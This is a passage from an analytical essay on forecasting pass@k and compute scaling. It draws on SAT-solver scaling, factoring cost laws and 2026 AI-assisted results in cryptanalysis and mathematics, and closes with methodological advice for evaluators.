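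In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) proved that n attempts per problem, even on an unlimited number of problems, reveal only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, where p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. When k exceeds n, many values of pass@k are consistent with those averages, except in special cases.

They used Brown and colleagues' record of 10,000 attempts per problem to calculate how wide the range is for Llama 3 models. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems. The last two columns apply to a hypothetical evaluator with unlimited problems of the same kind.

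| Model and benchmark | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range consistent with 16 attempts | Range consistent with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| 70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| 70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| 70B, Code Contests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

Real benchmarks leave much more uncertainty. With 128 MATH problems and 16 attempts at each, a 95% interval based only on the number of unsolved problems typically runs from almost zero to 42% for the 8B model. Singh and Singh deliberately made this interval crude, and using the full pattern of results would narrow it.

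They also fitted a beta distribution to the 64-attempt results. Its forecasts of the unsolved share at 1,000 attempts were too high by 33% and 43% on MATH and by 6% on Code Contests. On GSM8K, the forecast was 0.001%, about 200 times too low. The fitted distribution missed one of the 127 problems, which had a success rate of 0.0013, while all the others had rates above 0.2. The error is only 0.2 percentage points, which hardly matters for a test of mathematical ability, but the same mistake in a jailbreak test could lead testers to overlook the one request that a persistent attacker would get through.

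A theory of hardness could replace some of this guesswork about the unsolved problems. For DPLL with restarts at density 3.5, we used a success rate of 2^(−0.0115N), which is 10^(−3) for a formula with about 870 variables and 10^(−9) for one with about 2,600. An evaluator who knew the sizes of the unsolved formulas could tell these two cases apart without another attempt.

### Attempts that build on earlier ones

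All three methods assume that every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude systems that reflect on earlier failures, repair code after seeing test results, or adapt a jailbreak prompt to earlier refusals. In such systems, the success rate can rise as the model gathers information, or fall if it keeps repeating the same mistake.

Steps in longer reasoning build on one another, so they aren't independent attempts either. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) analyzes a simplified transformer that has to work out the weights in a linear formula from examples. Each reasoning step corrects the previous estimate, much as in Newton's method for solving equations. The paper measures a task's hardness by dividing the combined strength of all the skills the task uses by the strength of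 the weakest, and shows that harder tasks need more steps to reach a given error.

Extra reasoning steps can also make the answer worse. In this model, each step multiplies the error in each skill by roughly 1 − λ/γ, where λ is the skill's strength in the test question and γ is its strength in the training data. If the two are equal, the error nearly vanishes. If the skill is three times as strong in the question as in training, the factor is −2, so the estimate overshoots and the error doubles with every step. Pass@k can't fall as attempts are added, because a further attempt doesn't undo an earlier success. Forecasters therefore can't predict accuracy at a greater reasoning length from success counts at one length, and have to measure it at several.

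### How training changes the tail

A forecast from success counts applies only to the model that produced them. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studies a mathematical model in which further training makes repeated attempts more effective. A linear predictor learns from N noisy examples, and some questions are inherently noisier than others. For large k, the failure rate after k attempts is about

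P × k^(−β) + Q × k^(−γ).

The first term comes from inherently hard questions, and the second from questions that are hard only because the predictor hasn't learned enough. The exponent γ increases as the predictor's average error falls. The term with the smaller exponent shrinks more slowly and eventually dominates, so the observed exponent is the smaller of β and γ.

Suppose β is 1, and γ is 0.25 after 10,000 training examples. Ten times as many attempts then cut the failure rate by a factor of 1.8. When examples far outnumber parameters, γ grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so it reaches 1 with 40,000 examples, and ten times as many attempts cut the failure rate by a factor of 10. Further training still lowers the failure rate but doesn't make it fall any faster as attempts increase. Levi concludes that a developer should favor training until the exponent stops rising,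 then favor more attempts.

Two small experiments showed the same rise and plateau. One used an image classifier and pictures that people label inconsistently. The other trained a small language model on 10 to 6,309 GSM8K solutions written by a larger one. Levi cautions that a stronger language model may also make a task inherently easier, which would change β itself. The exponents for the Pythia models on MATH also rose with model size. A forecaster who applied an old model's exponent to its successor would probably underestimate the gain from extra attempts.

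Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to predict an expensive model's pass@k from cheaper models. For each k, they fitted

−log(pass@k) = E + A / C^a,

where C is training compute, to partly and fully trained Pythia models on 128 GSM8K problems. They then left out the most expensive one and predicted its results. At 1 and 100 attempts, the forecasts were reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of its training compute. At 10,000 attempts, the factor was about 30.

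The fit for a single attempt has E of about 2, which implies that no amount of training compute would raise pass@1 above roughly 14%. This limit applied to the way Pythia was trained and didn't carry over to a different model family. In the data Singh and Singh used, Llama 3 70B had a success rate above 20% on all but one GSM8K problem.

### Choosing training and test-time compute together

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, April 2026) combined the two kinds of forecast. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and k attempts take about 2Nk operations for each token position. A model one tenth the size can therefore make ten times as many attempts with the same inference compute. In one version of the method, α and β depend on N and D, so the beta formula above predicts pass@k for any combination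 of N, D and k.

The best models in the forecasts were much smaller than the usual rules recommend and were trained on far more data. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the best conventionally trained model had 455 million parameters. It could make about two attempts within the inference budget and scored 27.3%. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 12 times as much data for the same training compute, could make 27 attempts and scored 49.9%. Small models with extra training also did better on the other seven tasks.

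To test the forecasts, Roberts and colleagues fitted them to 85 conventional models and then predicted the results of 21 models that had received extra training. The relative error was 2.8% when they modeled the loss, a measure of prediction error, and 8.4% when they modeled accuracy directly. Both versions were somewhat too optimistic.

All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. One chart extends the recommendations to 10^25 training operations, about 400,000 times the largest training budget tested. The Pythia forecasts, by comparison, were reliable over a factor of only about 100. The scores are pass@k, so a small model's 27 guesses at a missing word are useful only if something else can pick out the correct one.

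### A procedure based on instance size

When problem instances come in different sizes, a forecaster can measure how the compute needed to solve them grows with size, instead of guessing the success rates of unsolved problems. Researchers already do this for SAT solvers. *Empirical Scaling Analyzer*, by Pushak, Mu and Hoos, describes a program that automates most of this analysis.

The forecaster first collects otherwise similar instances of several sizes and finds the median running time at each size. Pushak and colleagues calculate a lower limit for the median by counting unfinished runs as taking no time, and an upper limit by counting them as taking infinite time. The true median of the sample must lie between the two.

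The forecaster then sets the largest sizes aside, fits a polynomial curve and an exponential curve to the smaller ones, and uses both to predict the running time at the largest sizes. *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition* (Mu and Hoos, 2015) did this for kcnfs, a DPLL solver, on random formulas near the satisfiability threshold, fitting the curves to formulas with 200 to 400 variables. The table compares the median running times with predictions calculated from the paper's fitted curves.

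| Variables | Median time (seconds) | Exponential curve | Polynomial curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 (fitted) | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 400 (fitted) | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| 450 | 156 | 141 | 114 |
| 500 | 751 | 716 | 409 |
| 550 | 3,896 | 3,651 | 1,292 |

The curves are almost identical at 350 and 400 variables, but at 550 the polynomial predicts only a third of the actual time. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Mu and Hoos repeatedly resampled their measured running times and refitted both curves. At 550 variables, the exponential predictions ranged from 2,622 to 4,902 seconds and the polynomial ones from 972 to 1,402. Only the exponential curve, which has a hardness exponent of about 0.047, fits the measured median.

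For Walksat, the polynomial curve predicted better in the same test. At 1,000 variables, the polynomial curve predicted between 0.23 and 0.56 seconds, the exponential curve predicted between 1.2 and 4.2 seconds, and the measured median was 0.39 seconds.

Such a test can rule out a curve but can't prove that the remaining one holds at every size. A few Walksat runs with up to 5,000 variables also fitted a polynomial. But the estimated algorithmic thresholds for similar local search programs are 4.11 and 4.22, below the density of these formulas, so Walksat's running time may well grow faster than a polynomial at larger sizes.

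The instances in real benchmarks rarely differ only in size. Pushak and Hoos (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Analysis of Empirical Performance*, developed a version of the method for such benchmarks. On formulas from model checking, the running time of the solver lingeling often appeared to grow more slowly than any polynomial. This slow growth is specific to that collection of formulas, and larger formulas from another source could be much harder.

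For a language model, the evaluator could measure success rates at several problem sizes instead of running times. A hundred attempts per instance are enough to estimate rates down to a few percent. The evaluator could fit exponential and polynomial curves to those rates, then make a few thousand attempts per instance at one or two larger sizes to see which curve better predicts the rates there. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the sizes in the benchmark, where p is the predicted success rate at each size, gives a forecast of pass@k.

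The forecaster should give the range over which the forecast is meant to hold. In the kcnfs test, the largest size set aside was 550 variables, where the median time was 141 times that at 400. If we allow the median time to grow by the same factor again, a forecast based on all the data would extend to about 700 variables. The forecaster should also specify the model, prompt, token limit and checker, because Singh and Singh point out that changing the evaluation setup changes the success rates. They recommend separately reporting measured scores, the range of results consistent with those scores, and forecasts from a fitted curve. If the developer retrains the model, the evaluator has to measure the success rates again.

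## Limits that held and limits that moved as compute and models grew

Mu and Hoos tested their forecast for kcnfs on formulas at most 1.4 times as large as those they had fitted it to, using the same solver throughout. A longer forecast can fail because somebody finds a better algorithm. Several cases from 2026 let us compare the expected compute with the compute actually needed, starting with factoring, where the growth law is well known.

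### Factoring large numbers

RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. The best published method for large keys on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. Its running time grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)),

where n is the number to factor and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so it is better for comparing two sizes than for estimating the cost of one. For a number of 829 bits, ln n is about 575 and the exponent is 54.8. For 896 bits, the exponent is 56.7. The difference is 1.9, and e^1.9 is 6.7, so the larger number should take about seven times as much compute.

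| Size of the number | Compute relative to 829 bits |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | 6.7 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 |
| 2,048 bits | 230 billion |

This growth in the compute needed for factoring is subexponential, so each doubling of compute adds more bits to the largest number that can be factored than the previous doubling did. A doubling adds about 25 bits near 896 bits and about 41 bits near 2,048. Trying every divisor up to the square root would take about 12 billion times as long for an 896-bit number as for an 829-bit one.

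The 829-bit factoring record, set in February 2020, stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that Lu and Weis both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics processors.

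Neither record needs a new growth law to explain it. A sevenfold increase between February 2020 and September 2026 is a doubling every 2.4 years, which cheaper hardware and larger budgets could plausibly supply. The records don't test the formula precisely, because the computers and software had changed. Still, someone extrapolating from the dates of past records would have expected a long wait after September 3, whereas by the formula the next step needed only 2.6 times as much compute.

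By the same formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as the new record. Weis considers keys of that size vulnerable to many organizations with large fleets of graphics processors. In *New RSA number factored*, John D. Cook uses a version of the formula that corrects for the missing terms and estimates that an 862-bit key is about as strong as a 74-bit key in a system where an attacker has to try every key. Without the correction, the estimate would be 80 bits, or about 100 times as much work.

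A new algorithm could still make the formula obsolete. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the systems affected, so outsiders can't tell which estimates of the computation needed for an attack have changed. Bloomingbit, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the findings don't break 2,048-bit RSA.

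### HAWK and a smaller exponent

HAWK is a digital signature system, which lets a recipient check who sent a message. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), researchers from the university and the Dutch institute CWI helped design it to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000, and that the attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength.

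The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates for three versions of the system. The first row of the table is the expected work to recover a key, and the other two are counts of basic logical operations.

| Version | Cost of best attack before | Cost after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4 × 10^12 times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 8 × 10^31 times |

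The exponents in the table fell by 28% to 41%, while their rate of growth fell by nearly half. Moving from HAWK-512 to HAWK-1024 used to multiply the computation needed for an attack by 2^138, and now multiplies it by 2^74.

Attacks still require exponential compute and remain impractical against the two larger versions. But no realistic growth in hardware would have produced the same reduction. If compute doubled every two years, it would take 84 years to gain the factor of 2^42 that HAWK-512 lost in 60 hours. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

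Before July, the public evidence for HAWK's strength was that experts had looked for better attacks and failed. That is weaker evidence than a lower bound such as Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem on resolution proofs, which covers every solver of a certain kind, including ones nobody has written. A forecaster should ask which sort of evidence supports a compute curve before extending it far.

### A new growth law with no effect at current sizes

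In November 2026, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and several new encryption standards depend on the difficulty of finding particular points in one. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity, which makes the systems more efficient.

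A panel of cryptographers assessed the algorithm in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For lattices with a fixed number of components, each of size n, the running time is n^O(log n), where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant were 1 and the logarithm were in base 2, the cost would be 2^64 for n = 256, 2^81 for n = 512 and 2^100 for n = 1,024. If the exponent instead grew in proportion to n, starting from the same 2^64 at n = 256, the cost would be 2^256 for n = 1,024.

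The hidden constants are enormous, however. CIRG estimates that the algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to attack the smallest versions of the current standards, in which n is 256. Older attacks need far less computation than that and are already well beyond what is feasible. The standards also keep n fixed and gain strength by using more components, so the new growth law doesn't describe how much harder a stronger version is to attack.

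Ryan (2026) likewise concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the work doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG expects researchers to improve the algorithm soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed at sizes people use. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better attack for quantum computers on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG regards the second result as meaningful evidence that mainstream systems without that structure are secure.

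OpenAI's subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT is similar, because Szeider showed that it saves nothing on any formula a computer could store. OpenAI's October 2026 results also included a faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but its advantage is tiny. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use the Fourier method soon, but thinks mathematicians who understood the ideas behind such results would eventually find practical uses for some of them.

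### Mathematics benchmarks and open problems

FrontierMath's Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, looked like a limit when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 and the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

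Extra test-time compute is unlikely to explain most of that rise. In AISI's tests, raising the budget tenfold added 11.7 points on average on FrontierMath. At that rate, going from 5% to 97.6% would take about 80 million times as much compute. Even at the top of AISI's margin of error, it would take about 12,000 times as much. These estimates are rough because AISI tested only twelve problems and used later models than those available in July 2025. But the oldest models in its sample levelled off early, so they would probably have needed even more compute to reach 97.6%, if they could have reached it at all.

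Better models can still use more compute than their predecessors, so a single score for each model doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra compute. Researchers can't learn much more from Tier 4 either, because even an unlimited budget could add at most 2.4 points to GPT-6 Astra's score. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a replacement made up of problems that no person has solved.

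Open problems were also resolved quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months of 2026. Fewer were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and no earlier year had more than four.

Nothing in the historical record suggested such a change. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years and were resolved roughly as if each had the same small chance every year. At that rate, we would expect about 0.35 of 100 open problems to be resolved in six months, roughly one ninetieth of the number djbinder counted. AI Impacts used a different list of conjectures and warned of biases in it, but djbinder's count for the earlier period also implies fewer than one resolution a year.

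The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the relevant zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spaced lie on the line with real part 1/2. On October 6, OpenAI published a proof that none has a real part above 7/8, the first result to exclude a strip of constant width. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models. A forecaster who took the October result as a sign of slow progress towards 1/2 would have been wrong within seven weeks.

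The data don't support the possible explanation that AI models mainly search for counterexamples, which are often easy to check once found. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 78 counterexamples among 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. Models may still rely on heavy search, since they can also generate many candidate proofs and use a proof checker to reject the faulty ones.

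### The compute behind the results

The compute that developers reported for these results varies enormously.

| Result in 2026 | Reported compute |
|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, July | 60 hours, about $100,000 |
| Ten open problems, August | about $2,000 of tokens in total |
| Navier–Stokes, September | about 10,000 agents for 88 hours |
| Average of 372 results, October | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
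| Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm, October | 14 million output tokens |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 10,000 agents worked on the problem. If all of them ran throughout, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), a brief news summary, puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

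Most later results needed far less. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of three hours, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate to be 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI's August figure, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, works out at $200 per problem.

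These averages leave out failed attempts. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems in October and produced results on 372. OpenAI describes 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per result. By the estimate from Leech and colleagues, the whole effort would have cost $0.4 million to $4 million, possibly about as much as Navier–Stokes alone. Spreading a budget over many problems produces more solutions, as Meir and colleagues proved for repeated attempts, but it doesn't guarantee a solution to any particular problem.

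The average can also obscure results that used far more compute. OpenAI notes that the October result on the Riemann hypothesis didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that it used much more than three hours of compute.

We can't tell from the October success rate how many more problems the model would have solved with a larger budget. Suppose it made one attempt at each problem and 9.3% succeeded. With ten independent attempts, it would solve 62% of the problems if they all had the same success rate, but still only 9.3% if it always solved those and could never solve the others. The result could fall anywhere between the two, depending on how success rates vary across problems. Running the model again on a random sample of the failures would narrow the range considerably.

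Success rates also depend on which problems the developer chooses. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported 45% in an earlier announcement, but the difference doesn't imply that its model had become worse.

### Better models or more agents

In its account of Navier–Stokes, OpenAI mentions both a better model and a very large budget. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a "step change in performance" of an internal model was one reason it started the project. OpenAI had also heard rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It tried its model on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, so Navier–Stokes was the success among several attempts.

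In a smaller effort on related problems, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster worked with Claude and OpenAI's Codex for almost a year before making a breakthrough on August 15. The two groups dispute how much one influenced the other. The smaller effort suggests that 10,000 agents may not have been necessary, but it relied on two expert mathematicians and took much longer.

To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the number of agents, we would need to run both the old and new models with one agent and with 10,000, and repeat each combination enough times to estimate how often it succeeds. The 88-hour run covers only the new model with 10,000 agents. The October results show that the newer internal model can solve many open problems with a single agent, which is evidence that the model is important, but they don't show whether it could have solved Navier–Stokes that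 way.

### Old SAT solvers on new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran this kind of crossed experiment in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, testing SAT solvers from about 20 years earlier on new computers and new solvers on computers from about 20 years earlier. They found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

Their result concerns the formulas they tested, which are similar to the collections solver developers use to tune their programs. It doesn't imply that algorithms will contribute as much on random formulas near the satisfiability threshold, or in the next 20 years.

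DPLL at density 3.5 shows why the two kinds of progress are hard to separate. A typical run takes about 2^(0.035N) steps without restarts and about N × 2^(0.011N) with them. The table shows the largest formula each version can solve in 2^35 steps, and in 1,000 times as many steps on a faster computer. The figures omit constant factors.

| Method | Old computer | Computer 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
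| Without restarts | 1,000 variables | 1,285 variables |
| With restarts | about 2,170 variables | about 3,040 variables |

The faster computer alone adds 285 variables, and restarts alone add 1,170. Together they add 2,040, which is 585 more than the sum. The extra 585 come from using the better method on the faster computer, so they can't be attributed to either change alone. We would credit the computer with 285 variables if we upgraded it first, but with 870 if we upgraded it after adding restarts.

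The same problem arises with language models, because newer ones usually gain more from large token budgets. Measuring the value of test-time compute with an old model may therefore underestimate what it will add to a new one, while measuring it with the new model will credit compute with part of what better training made possible. A statement such as "half the progress came from inference" needs to specify the starting model and token budget.

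Restarts help so much because they reduce the exponent. Cutting the computation per step tenfold would add only about 95 variables to the size of problem that can be solved. Lowering a language model's price per token is like reducing the computation per step, while training the model so that its success rate falls more slowly with problem size is like reducing the exponent.

### Current curves of accuracy against budget

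McFadyen and colleagues at AISI ran large-budget tests that are probably still the widest published measurements of this kind for named frontier models. Some of their curves bent early and others were still rising at 10 million tokens, depending on the benchmark and the model, so no single slope or point of diminishing returns applies to all frontier models.

The curves also stop before some of the budgets that developers now use. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. A test capped at one million tokens would have allowed about 7% of that. A single successful run doesn't show how often the model would succeed with the same budget, or whether it might sometimes succeed with much less.

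The figures for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4 and for the internal models on open problems measure performance under particular conditions. To plot performance against compute, a developer could rerun the October problems with the same model at, for example, 0.3, 3 and 30 hours of compute each. The developer would need to keep the prompts and tools the same and report failures as well as successes. Running an older model at the same three budgets would show how much better the newer one does at each, and whether the gap widens as compute grows.
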